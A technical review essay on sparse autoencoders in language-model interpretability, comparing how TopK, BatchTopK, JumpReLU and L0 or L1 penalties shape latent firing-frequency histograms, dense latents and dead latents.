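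In 2024, Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on one layer of GPT-2 Small and one layer of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions harmed its predictions less. They also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK was better on both measures at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower reconstruction error at every level but harmed predictions less only at k = 16, the sparsest setting.

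These results are good evidence that fixing the average active count gives better reconstruction than fixing the count for every token. The comparison with JumpReLU is less conclusive, because the two measures disagree on the larger model. JumpReLU's L0 also can't be set directly, so the researchers adjusted its penalty to get close to each k. They didn't test whether people could interpret the latents.

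### Does BatchTopK hold back frequent latents?

BatchTopK ranks activations across the whole batch, which favors latents with large values. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* that this creates an "activation lottery", in which latents that fire rarely but very strongly displace weaker, steadier ones. If so, BatchTopK would shift the histogram toward lower firing frequencies for reasons unrelated to how often concepts occur.

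They tested this on a small model, Pythia-160M. For each batch, they scored all latents on their pre-activations across the batch, then ran BatchTopK on only the kℓ highest-scoring latents. With two of the scoring rules, the share of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens was two to three times as high as with ordinary BatchTopK. They conclude that BatchTopK systematically underuses dense latents.

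The experiment doesn't really support this, because restricting the pool raises frequencies by simple arithmetic. A batch of n tokens still has nk firings, but now only kℓ latents can fire, so the average latent in the pool fires on nk/(n·kℓ) = 1/ℓ of the tokens, or 20% when ℓ = 5. A latent's long-run frequency will be lower if the pool changes between batches, but we should expect more dense latents even if BatchTopK had no bias against them.

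The scoring rules are also a poor test of the theory. One of them scores a latent by the square root of the sum of its squared pre-activations. Oozeer and colleagues say that this prefers a latent that fires at 10 on half of the tokens to one that fires at 100 on 5% of them. But the sum of squares per token is 50 for the first latent and 500 for the second, so the rarer, stronger latent scores higher. The second successful rule uses the sum of squares without the square root, which gives the same ranking. The lottery may still be real, since BatchTopK doesn't correct for natural differences in scale between latents, but this experiment doesn't show how much it affects the histogram.

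### Varied counts do not imply varied frequencies

More variation in active counts across tokens doesn't necessarily mean more variation in firing frequencies across latents. In a table of firings with one row per token and one column per latent, active counts are row sums and frequencies are column averages. Suppose an SAE has four latents, and half of all tokens activate one latent at random while the other half activate three at random. The active count is either 1 or 3, but every latent has a frequency of one half.

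*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by treating SAE training as the Bayesian problem of finding the most probable latent values given the activations. The reconstruction error measures how well the values fit the activations. Any sparsity penalty or constraint corresponds to a prior, which is an assumption about which values are likely before seeing the activations.

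Let nₜ be the active count of token t. TopK imposes a separate constraint on every token, nₜ = k. The standard way to include a constraint in an optimization problem is to add it to the loss with a coefficient called a Lagrange multiplier. Because TopK has one constraint per token, it needs one multiplier per token:

Σₜ [ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λₜ(nₜ − k)² ]

BatchTopK has only one constraint for the whole batch, which is that the mean of nₜ is k. So all tokens share one multiplier:

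Σₜ [ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ(nₜ − k) ]

Since λk is a constant, the second expression amounts to charging a price of λ for every firing, the same on every token. A hard token can have many active latents if each one reduces the error by more than the price. This matches the thresholds in the example, where TopK had a different one for each token and BatchTopK had one for all three. It also makes BatchTopK a close relative of the L0 penalty, which charges a fixed price per firing too, except that with BatchTopK the price adjusts itself until the average count is k. (In a later step, Lubana and colleagues replace nₜ − k with its absolute value. That would penalize any token with an unusual count, which BatchTopK doesn't do, so the linear version seems more accurate.)

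Lubana and colleagues derive that, for a given active count, both priors treat every set of latents of that size as equally likely, because neither constraint distinguishes between latents. Every latent therefore has the same expected frequency, k/M, which is about 0.0026 for an SAE with M = 12,288 latents and k = 32. Both priors imply a frequency histogram with a single spike, even though BatchTopK's prior lets the active count vary.

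Real histograms look nothing like this. In Llama Scope, for example, firing frequencies span several powers of ten. The spread must therefore come from the other part of the problem, fitting the activations, and from how training searches for a solution.

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE illustrates the difference between active counts and firing frequencies. For each latent, it keeps the m tokens with the highest pre-activations. In the simplest form, m is the same for all latents, so every latent fires equally often, while the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

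When Ayonrinde replaced this flat histogram by letting m follow a Zipf curve, so that some latents fired much more often than others, the score for how well the language model works with the reconstructions improved by more than 10%. This suggests that uneven frequencies suit the activations better than equal ones. But the test was somewhat biased toward that result, because Ayonrinde normally trains the SAE with Mutual Choice first and adds the Feature Choice constraint only for fine-tuning. By then, the latents have probably already developed uneven frequencies. The Zipf curve's parameters can also be fitted to an existing SAE's frequencies, so the improvement doesn't show that this particular curve is a property of the language model.

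### One dictionary, several histograms

An SAE's weights determine its pre-activations, and the activation function determines which of them count as firings, so researchers can train an SAE with one activation function and use it with another. In the three-token example, replacing TopK with a fixed threshold of 0.6 would leave L0 at 2 but raise latent 1's firing frequency from two thirds to 1 and lower latent 3's from two thirds to one third.

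BatchTopK practically requires such a switch, because during training a token's active latents depend on the rest of the batch. If we remove token 3 from the example, the budget is 4, and token 2 has three active latents instead of one, although nothing about token 2 has changed. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this problem after training by using a single global threshold. They record the smallest positive value that survives in each batch and average it over many batches:

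θ = mean over batches of min{ f : f > 0 }

A latent then fires whenever its pre-activation is above θ, whatever else is in the batch. This is now the normal way to use BatchTopK. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as part of the method. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which learns a timescale for each latent, also estimates its threshold from training statistics. The switch probably changes little if the training batches are large. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 values per batch, so the cutoff should be almost the same from batch to batch.

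Llama Scope makes a bigger change by training its SAEs with TopK but releasing them with a fixed threshold, set so that k latents fire per token on average over the training data. One reason the researchers give is that a latent should not be inactive merely because others are stronger, as happened to latent 3 on token 3.

With a fixed threshold, L0 can also change with the text. Llama Scope's SAEs were trained with k = 50 on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. In documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose to 55 towards the end, raising the mean firing frequency there by 10%. This may reflect a real property of language models, since Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and Lubana and colleagues found that the estimated number of dimensions in a model's activations grows steadily with position. With TopK, L0 would have stayed at 50, and any such increase would have shown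 up only in the reconstruction error.

How well an SAE works with a new activation rule depends on its training. Gao and colleagues took SAEs trained with TopK and varied the number of active latents afterwards. Raising it slightly above the original k still reduced the error, but raising it further made the error substantially worse. A fixed threshold did as well as TopK when L0 was below the original k, but worse when L0 was above it. They interpret this as a kind of overfitting to one value of k.

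To prevent it, they trained with two values of k at once, adding one eighth of the error at 4k to the error at k. This variant, Multi-TopK, works across the whole range of active counts and with either rule, but is slightly worse than plain TopK at k. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues extend the idea in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) with HierarchicalTopK, which averages the reconstruction errors from using only the strongest latent, the strongest two, and so on up to k.

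They also measured the cost of switching rules directly, on Gemma 2 2B. They compared TopK with a fixed threshold that gives the same average count of 64:

| Training method | Change in explained variance with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|
| TopK | −0.0066 (from 0.8577 to 0.8511) |
| BatchTopK | +0.0013 |
| HierarchicalTopK | almost none |

For the TopK SAE, the unexplained share of variance rises from 14.2% to 14.9%, a relative increase of about 5%. Balagansky and colleagues consider the difference insignificant, and it is small for reconstruction, but explained variance is a poor guide to changes in firing frequency. Latents near the cutoff have the smallest values of those that fire, so adding or removing their firings barely affects the reconstruction. But every firing counts equally in a frequency histogram, and a latent that is usually near the cutoff could gain or lose much of its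 frequency.

Anyone comparing histograms therefore needs to know which activation rule the SAEs used when their firings were counted, as well as during training. Llama Scope labels its frequency plots as TopK SAEs, but it evaluated the SAEs after post-processing, so the plots probably show firings above a fixed threshold.

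## How does JumpReLU set a threshold for each latent, and why does an L0 penalty tolerate dense latents?

After training, a BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all its latents. JumpReLU, the activation function that Rajamanoharan and colleagues brought to SAEs in 2024, has a separate threshold for each latent and learns it during training:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the latent's pre-activation and θ is its threshold, which is always positive. With θ = 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 0.6 stays 0.6. JumpReLU can therefore zero out small pre-activations without shrinking larger ones. A ReLU with its bias lowered by 0.5 would fire on the same tokens but turn 0.6 into 0.1.

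The loss is the reconstruction error plus an L0 penalty:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of latents that fire on the token, so every firing costs λ.

The earlier Gated SAE is a JumpReLU SAE when its two paths share their encoder directions, with thresholds that depend on its biases and scale factors, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains in its review of the field. The two methods differ in their loss. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses JumpReLU as the main method for a set of SAEs on Qwen3 models.

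### Training a step function

Gradient training adjusts a parameter according to how the loss changes when the parameter changes slightly, but a slight change in θ usually leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose a latent has z = 1 on some token, firing would reconstruct the token perfectly, and λ = 0.04. The latent fires for any θ below 1, giving a loss of 0.04, and doesn't fire for any higher θ, giving a loss of 1. The loss is flat on both sides of this jump, so the gradient is zero and training never moves θ. A batch of 4,096 tokens has more jumps, but the loss is still flat between them.

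The average loss over all possible text does have a slope, though. As a height cutoff rises, the share of people taller than it falls in jumps in a sample of ten, but almost smoothly in a whole country, at a rate that depends on how many people are close to that height. The goal of training is to reduce the average loss, so the task is to estimate its slope from one batch at a time.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues do this with a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its output with the true step, but when the training program works backwards to find gradients, it replaces the step's derivative with an invented one. If z is inside a window of width ε centred on θ, the program uses

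- −θ/ε as the derivative of the latent's value with respect to θ
- −1/ε as the derivative of the firing count with respect to θ

Both derivatives are zero outside the window. Inside it, they are the slopes of a ramp that replaces the sudden drop, taking the latent's value from about θ to 0 and its count from 1 to 0. The window is rectangular because that was the simplest choice, and smoother shapes gave similar results.

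The window is also very narrow. The researchers rescale activations to a mean squared length of 1 and set ε to 0.001. A smaller ε would make the estimate noisier, and a larger one would bias it by including tokens too far from the threshold. In the discussion under the forum post announcing the method, *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, Rajamanoharan said that hardly any activations in a batch fall inside the window, even for the latents that fire most often.

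For a rough estimate, suppose that when a latent's concept is present, its pre-activations are spread evenly over a range of 0.5 that includes the threshold. If the concept appears on 10% of tokens, about 0.8 tokens per batch land in the window. If it appears on one token in 10,000, one lands there about every 1,200 batches, or about 1,600 times in a full training run of 8 billion tokens. Rajamanoharan argues that this works because each update is small, so the noise averages out over many steps. He also suspected that the penalty matters only for latents frequent enough to fire within a typical batch. If so, the thresholds of rare latents are probably the least well trained.

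Thresholds can also be slow to move. They start at 0.001, and the SAE learns the logarithm of θ, which keeps θ positive. With a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ and the researchers' optimizer, that logarithm changes by at most about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per step on average. A hundredfold rise in θ would then take at least 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a later forum post, reports that L0 hardly drops for the first billion tokens with the original recipe, and slow thresholds may be part of the reason.

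### The gradient, term by term

Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of the average loss exactly. For latent i, it is

( E[ Iᵢ(x) | zᵢ = θᵢ ] − λ ) · qᵢ(θᵢ)

with

Iᵢ(x) = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and E[… | zᵢ = θᵢ] is an average over tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. The last factor, qᵢ(θᵢ), is the density of pre-activations at the threshold.

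Raising θ by a tiny amount δ stops the latent from firing on tokens whose pre-activations lie between θ and θ + δ, which are a fraction q(θ)·δ of all tokens. On each of these tokens, the SAE avoids the penalty λ but loses the firing's contribution to the reconstruction, which is I on average. If I is larger than λ, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is positive and training lowers the threshold; if I is smaller, training raises it.

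The formula for I follows from the squared error. Let r be the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained, and let d have length one. If the latent fires with the value θ, the error falls from ‖r‖² to ‖r − θd‖², a reduction of

2θ d·r − θ²

The paper's formula gives the same result if we treat a latent exactly at its threshold as half firing, so that x̂ includes half its contribution.

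In a real batch, no pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, so the correct average comes from the tokens on either side. Suppose the encoder is perfect, so z = d·r. Just above the threshold, the latent fires and leaves no error along d, so I is 0. Just below it, the latent does not fire and the error along d is about θ, so I is about 2θ². If the window contains equal numbers of both, the average is about θ².

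The threshold therefore settles where θ² = λ, or θ = √λ. With λ = 0.04, that is 0.2. If θ were 0.1, the weakest firings would each remove only 0.01 of error while adding 0.04 of penalty, so training would raise the threshold. If θ were 0.3, training would lower it, because firing on a token just below the threshold would remove about 0.09 of error and add the same 0.04 of penalty. The density q multiplies both the error removed and the penalty added, so it affects how fast the threshold moves but not where it settles.

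### Why two latents can need different thresholds

If every encoder were perfect, every threshold would be √λ and learning them separately would be pointless. Real pre-activations are noisy, because directions overlap. Suppose that, among tokens at the threshold, the concept is really present with probability P. On the rest, the pre-activation comes from other concepts, which other latents already explain, so firing only adds error. The average saving from a firing is then θ²(2P − 1), and the threshold settles where

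θ²(2P − 1) = λ

When P is below one half, firing makes the reconstruction worse on average, so the threshold rises however small λ is.

P depends on how common the concept is, so rarer concepts get higher thresholds. In an invented example, one concept is present on 50% of tokens and another on 1%. Each latent's pre-activation is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, and its mean is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. With λ = 0.5, the common concept's threshold settles at 1.11 and the rare one's at 1.62. The table compares using these separate thresholds with using either value for both latents.

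| Thresholds | Measured frequency, true frequency 50% | Measured frequency, true frequency 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate (1.11 and 1.62) | 49% | 0.8% |
| Both 1.11 | 49% | 2.3% |
| Both 1.62 | 39% | 0.8% |

No single threshold suits both latents. At 1.11, the rare latent fires more than twice as often as its concept appears, and at 1.62, the common latent misses more than a fifth of its concept's occurrences. So even though the L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every firing, noise can make the learned thresholds depend on how often each concept appears.

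*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* argues more generally that JumpReLU should beat BatchTopK wherever latents need different thresholds. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that the learned thresholds do differ between latents and are well below BatchTopK's shared cutoff, at least with Anthropic's variant of the training method. But separate thresholds don't guarantee better reconstruction, as Bussmann and colleagues found on GPT-2 Small.

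### What the L0 penalty does to a dense latent

A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds λ/2 to the average loss, the same as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. The penalty depends only on the latents' total firing frequency, however it is spread among them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude from this that the penalty puts too little pressure on dense latents to prevent them, as long as they help with reconstruction.

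The way the SAE trains makes the pressure weaker still. The L0 penalty has no gradient for the encoder and decoder weights, and the straight-through estimator supplies one only for the thresholds. The weights learn purely to reconstruct, as in a TopK SAE. The penalty can therefore act on a dense latent directly only by raising its threshold, which removes its weakest firings. If most of its firings each save more error than λ, the latent stays dense. (Anthropic's variant differs here, because it lets these gradients reach all the weights and replaces the L0 penalty with a tanh penalty.)

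This explains why an L0 penalty allows dense latents, but not why it would lead to more of them than an L1 penalty does. The L1 penalty is also a sum over latents with no term for how often each one fires, so a thousand firings of a given strength add the same penalty whether they come from one latent or a thousand. The difference must come from something else, which a simplified case helps to identify.

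### Four mechanisms in one simple case

Suppose the decoder directions are fixed and orthonormal, the encoder can choose the best possible value f for every latent, and the activation's projection z onto each direction is zero or positive. The squared error is then a constant plus a separate term, (z − f)², for each latent, so we can treat each latent on its own.

Under an L0 penalty, firing with f = z removes an error of z² and adds a penalty of λ, so the latent should fire when z > √λ. Under an L1 penalty, the threshold is λ/2, as derived earlier. These are the standard hard and soft thresholding rules from signal processing. *Beyond ℓ₁ sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023), a study of image coding in the brain, uses hard thresholding with the threshold at the square root of the penalty. *Iterative Cauchy Thresholding* (2020) gives λ/2 for soft thresholding.

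| Mechanism | The latent fires when | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | z > λ/2 | z − λ/2 |
| L0 penalty with JumpReLU | z > √λ | z |
| BatchTopK | z > a cutoff for the whole batch | z |
| TopK | z > a cutoff for that token | z |

The first three rules each compare every latent on every token with a single threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove firings, so if we adjust λ and k until the three SAEs have the same L0, they select the same firings (ignoring exact ties and treating the whole dataset as one batch). Each latent then has the same frequency under all three rules, so the histograms are identical.

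The three-token example from the comparison of TopK and BatchTopK shows this. BatchTopK with k = 2 had a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7. An L0 penalty with λ = 0.36 and an L1 penalty with λ = 1.2 both put the threshold at 0.6, so they select the same six firings as BatchTopK, and only TopK gives different frequencies. The L1 penalty also makes each active value 0.6 too small, but that doesn't affect which latents fire.

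With these idealised fixed directions, choosing L0 over L1 can't cause dense latents. Real SAEs break two of the assumptions. Their encoders are noisy, which is why separate thresholds matter, and the sparsity mechanism influences the directions they learn.

### Which directions are worth learning?

The following argument is illustrative, not an experimental finding. It keeps the assumptions of the simple case but no longer fixes which directions the SAE's limited number of latents represent. It compares L0 and L1 penalties with the same threshold τ, so λ = τ² for L0 and λ = 2τ for L1.

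Without a latent for some direction, a token with projection z has an error of z² along it. With an L0 penalty, a latent replaces this error with a cost of τ², so the loss falls by

z² − τ²

With an L1 penalty, the latent has the value z − τ. It leaves an error of τ² and adds a penalty of 2τ(z − τ), so the loss falls by

z² − τ² − 2τ(z − τ) = (z − τ)²

The two gains are similar for strong firings and very different for weak ones:

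| Projection z | Gain per firing, L0 | Gain per firing, L1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2τ | 0.44τ² | 0.04τ² | 11 |
| 2τ | 3τ² | τ² | 3 |
| 10τ | 99τ² | 81τ² | 1.2 |

Suppose a latent can represent only one of two directions. The first has a projection of 1.2τ on 20% of tokens, so a latent for it would be dense but weak. The second has a projection of 6τ on 0.1% of tokens. Under L0, representing the dense direction lowers the average loss by 0.088τ², compared with 0.035τ² for the rare one, so the dense direction is the better choice. Under L1, the reductions are 0.008τ² and 0.025τ², which favors the rare direction. To match the rare direction, the weak one would have to be active on about 8% of tokens under L0 and 63% under L1.

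In the simple case, the directions in a JumpReLU SAE respond to the full L0 gain, even though the penalty included in that gain doesn't train them. Suppose training turns a direction slightly, so that its projection on some token grows from z to z + δ. The reconstruction error falls by about 2zδ, and the L0 gain rises by the same amount, because the penalty for firing hasn't changed. Tokens that cross the threshold don't affect this, since the gain there is zero. Under L1, the gain rises by only 2(z − τ)δ. The pull towards the weak direction is therefore six times as strong under L0 as under L1 at z = 1.2τ, but nearly equal at 10τ.

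The same reasoning applies to BatchTopK. It has no penalty, but it fixes the number of firings per batch, so each firing displaces the weakest one. The displaced firing would have removed an error of about τ², so the net gain is again z² − τ². TopK has the same formula, with each token's own cutoff in place of τ. By this argument, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and TopK should all favor dense, weak directions more than L1 does.

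The argument fits the dense latents in Anthropic's earlier tanh experiment. It also fits a comparison by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty. However, the argument doesn't show how common weak, widespread directions are in real activations. If there were none, L0 and L1 would favor much the same directions. The argument also doesn't account for overlap between directions, which can change what an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on artificial data with 50 features at right angles to each other, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed features together and had a lower error (2.73) than an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 (4.88).

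Work on image coding provides some evidence that the choice of penalty has little effect on the directions learned. Rentzeperis and colleagues learned sets of 500 directions from small patches of natural photographs, using an L1 penalty, hard thresholding and two other methods. The L1 and hard-thresholding directions had similar distributions of orientation selectivity, a measure of how narrowly each direction responds to lines at a particular angle. Encoding images with one method but using directions learned by another barely changed the error or the number of active units. However, the researchers matched the methods by reconstruction error instead of L0, and they counted active units per image, not how often each unit was active. Two sets of directions could therefore agree on these measures and still have different frequency histograms.

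### The unchecked swap

The direct test would be to keep JumpReLU, replace the L0 penalty with L1, and count the dense latents. In the discussion under the announcement, a reader asked whether the better reconstructions and the dense latents came from the activation function, the penalty or both. Rajamanoharan replied that they couldn't swap JumpReLU for a ReLU in their setup, because without thresholds the penalty would have nothing to train. His team had tried replacing L0 with L1, but the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was worse, and not significantly better than that of Gated SAEs. They hadn't checked how this affected the dense latents. He guessed that replacing L0 with L1 would remove them, since he thinks of Gated SAEs as roughly JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 loss.

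The guess agrees with the argument above, but Gated SAEs support it less than they seem to. Their original loss penalises only the gate, so the decoder directions learn from the unpenalised reconstruction, just as in a JumpReLU SAE. By the reasoning about gradients, they should be pulled towards weak directions in the same way. Whatever keeps very dense latents rare in Gated SAEs presumably acts through the encoder, which the penalty does train.

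The worse trade-off is easier to explain, because in the simple case the best JumpReLU SAE under an L1 penalty is the ordinary L1 solution, in which the threshold does nothing and shrinkage returns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best reconstruction an SAE can achieve without dense latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage comes from the dense latents, and any change to the loss that removes them, whether L1 or a frequency penalty, would lose some of that advantage.

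## What do the histograms look like side by side?

If an L0 penalty and TopK favor weak, widespread directions more than an L1 penalty does, SAEs trained with either of them should have more dense latents than L1 SAEs at the same L0. A few groups have measured firing frequencies for more than one method, and their results partly support this.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the fullest comparison when they introduced JumpReLU SAEs. They trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with 131,072 latents on activations after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, at a range of sparsity levels. They trained each one on 8 billion tokens and counted firings over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Smith and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, later compared the same three methods at the same width on layer 20 of the chat-tuned version of the model.

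Cunningham and Conerly compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard L1 SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024*, which the company asks readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained the broadest set of SAEs, more than 200 across seven methods, for their benchmark *SAEBench*.

These comparisons differ in what they hold equal, and most of them leave out the plain L1 SAE:

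| Comparison | Methods | Held equal | Plain L1 SAE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | JumpReLU, TopK, Gated | Width, plus damage to the model's predictions in one plot and L0 in another | No, Gated instead |
| Smith and colleagues | JumpReLU, TopK, Gated | Width, layer and training data | No, Gated instead |
| Karvonen and colleagues | L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and two others | Width, target L0, training data and its order | Yes |
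| Balagansky and colleagues | TopK with two different training losses | k = 128 | No |

### Two cutoffs, two answers

A latent is usually called dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. By that cutoff, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more dense latents than Gated SAEs, and that JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs or fewer. Dense latents always made up less than 0.06% of an SAE's latents, and the sparsest SAEs had almost none. These results are for the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model reads from and adds to.

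At a cutoff of 1%, the order changed. Gated SAEs had about as many latents with firing frequencies above the cutoff as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among SAEs with higher L0 and better reconstructions.

The plot behind both results matches the SAEs by how much their reconstructions damage the language model's predictions, not by L0. This affects the comparison because Gated SAEs reconstruct less accurately than JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, so they need a higher L0 to do as little damage. If a JumpReLU SAE needs an L0 of 70 and a Gated SAE needs 84, the Gated SAE's mean firing frequency is 20% higher, because their widths are the same. We should then expect the Gated SAE to have more latents above any given cutoff.

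That makes the result at 10% more convincing, since Gated SAEs had fewer dense latents even though they probably had more firings in total, but it makes the result at 1% less convincing, because the extra firings could account for some of the extra latents. The same caution applies, more weakly, to the comparison of JumpReLU and TopK, because JumpReLU often reconstructs slightly better at a given L0 and so may have slightly fewer firings at equal damage.

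A second plot avoids the problem by comparing the histograms of SAEs that all have an L0 of about 70. The JumpReLU and TopK histograms have a small separate bump of high-frequency latents at the right-hand end. The Gated histogram has no such bump, but it has what Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a "shoulder", a group of latents with frequencies between 1% and 10% that the other two histograms lack. The difference at the 1% cutoff therefore isn't only a result of unequal L0. (The vertical axis of this plot is logarithmic too, because on a linear axis the bump would be almost invisible.)

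An invented example shows how one SAE can have more latents above 10% and another more above 1%, with the same L0. Suppose each has 131,072 latents and an L0 of 70, of which 55 firings come from latents with frequencies below 1%. The two SAEs distribute the other 15 firings differently:

| | Where the other 15 firings come from | Latents above 10% | Latents above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a bump | 50 latents that each fire on 30% of tokens | 50 | 50 |
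| SAE with a shoulder | 500 latents that each fire on 3% of tokens | 0 | 500 |

Using only the 10% cutoff would suggest that the first SAE has the problem with frequent latents, but using only the 1% cutoff would suggest the opposite.

One way a Gated SAE could end up with a shoulder instead of a bump is by learning the same dense latents as a JumpReLU SAE but cutting off their weaker firings, so that a latent that would have fired on 20% of tokens fires on 5%. This can't be the whole explanation, because cutting firings only lowers the frequencies of existing latents. The latents in the bump are already above 1%, so the number above 1% would not rise.

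The other possibility is splitting, in which several less frequent latents replace one dense latent. Smith and colleagues worry in a footnote that a penalty on frequent latents may merely break a dense latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret, and add that the same could be happening in Gated SAEs. They didn't test this, but one could check whether groups of latents in the shoulder collectively fire on the tokens where a single JumpReLU latent fires. If they do, the lower number of dense latents in Gated SAEs is weak evidence about which parts of the activation the two methods represent.

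The finding at 10% has some independent support. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Cunningham and Conerly had found that TopK SAEs tend to have more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs. Smith and colleagues also found high-frequency latents in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. So teams at two companies agree on how TopK and Gated SAEs compare, but the evidence on JumpReLU comes from one team and two versions of one model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report very similar results from preliminary experiments on the smaller Pythia models, but they mention only reconstruction and interpretability, not frequency.

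### How many firings come from dense latents?

In these SAEs, 0.06% of the width is at most 78 latents, but they can account for a much larger share of the firings. If 78 latents each fire on 10% of tokens, together they average 7.8 firings per token. All the SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100, so that would be more than 7.8% of all firings.

The true figure could be lower or higher, because there are at most 78 dense latents and each has a frequency of at least 10%. The table gives the firings per token for a few combinations. With an L0 of 100, these numbers are also percentages of all firings.

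| | Mean frequency 10% | Mean frequency 20% | Mean frequency 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dense latents | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 78 dense latents | 7.8 | 15.6 | 31.2 |

The dense latents' exact share of all activations is the sum of their firing frequencies divided by L0, but the published plots count latents instead of summing their frequencies. Even the lowest figure in the table is large for so few latents. With an L0 of 100, the average latent in such an SAE fires on 0.076% of tokens, so one latent at the 10% cutoff fires as often as 131 average latents combined.

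The SAEs also had far fewer dense latents than their sparsity setting permits. The frequencies add up to L0, so at most L0/c latents can have frequencies above a cutoff c. With an L0 of 100, up to 1,000 latents, or 0.76% of the width, could be above 10%. The observed maximum is less than a tenth of that.

Percentages of latents are also hard to compare across widths. The same 78 latents would make up 0.48% of an SAE with 16,384 latents, eight times the percentage, but would fire just as often. Comparing the number of dense latents, or their share of firings, works better.

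The gap between latents and firings also affects interpretability studies. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people each rate one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in total. The raters found the three methods similarly interpretable. But only 270 of these latents came from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and if at most 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 270 should contain at most about 0.16 dense latents on average. (The real number may be a little higher, since the team usually excluded very rare latents before sampling.) The ratings therefore provide almost no evidence about dense latents. The same researchers found that dense latents tend to be less interpretable, though this tendency is weaker in sparser SAEs.

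Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's auto-interp score by its firing frequency. This score measures how well a language model's explanation of a latent predicts when the latent fires. Weighting makes the average describe a typical firing instead of a typical latent. Their unweighted scores showed no clear pattern across methods, but after weighting, Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. At every sparsity level they tested, latents that fired more often had lower scores. Fewer dense latents thus appear to make the average firing easier to explain, although this could also reflect other differences between the SAEs.

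### Dead latents depend on the recipe

At the low-frequency end of the histogram, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in either JumpReLU or TopK SAEs, counting a latent as dead if it fired less than once in ten million tokens. JumpReLU did not need an extra loss like the AuxK term used with TopK, so its result is better evidence about the method itself.

With their original loss, Gated SAEs had about 40% dead latents at layer 20, even though they were the only method for which the researchers used resampling, which periodically resets dead latents. With a modified loss, they no longer needed resampling to avoid dead latents.

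Both versions use the same gating mechanism, so the activation function evidently doesn't determine the number of dead latents. The modified version uses Anthropic's length-weighted L1 penalty, lets the decoder columns' lengths vary freely from a starting value of 0.1, and lets an auxiliary loss term train the decoder. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell which kept the latents alive. Initialization probably doesn't explain the difference, because all the SAEs began with encoder weights that mirrored the decoder, though Karvonen and colleagues found a similar initialization important for avoiding dead latents.

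Dead latents also change the rest of the histogram. If 40% of 131,072 latents are dead, the remaining 78,600 or so account for all the firings. At an L0 of 70, the mean frequency is then 0.053% over all latents but 0.089% over the live ones. The plot comparing SAEs at an L0 of 70 leaves out latents with no firings, so in this case it would show a mean about two thirds higher than if every latent were alive. We need to know how many latents a plot omits before we attribute a rightward shift to the sparsity mechanism.

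Reviving dead latents has almost no direct effect on the right-hand end of the histogram. If AuxK revives 10,000 latents and each then fires on one token in a million, together they add 0.01 firings per token. Only the TopK SAEs used AuxK, but this can't directly explain their bump of dense latents, which involves several firings per token. AuxK could still have an indirect effect, since a revived latent may change what other latents learn.

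### BatchTopK is mostly missing

Few published studies compare BatchTopK's firing frequencies with those of other methods. Bussmann and colleagues compared it with TopK and JumpReLU but plotted active counts, not firing frequencies. Oozeer and colleagues counted dense latents, but only to compare ordinary BatchTopK with their own variants.

The SAEs from *SAEBench* are well suited to fill this gap. Karvonen and colleagues trained all seven methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. For each combination of layer, width and method, they aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, though the methods with a sparsity penalty could only approximate these targets. They kept the other main settings, including the order of the training data, the same for every SAE.

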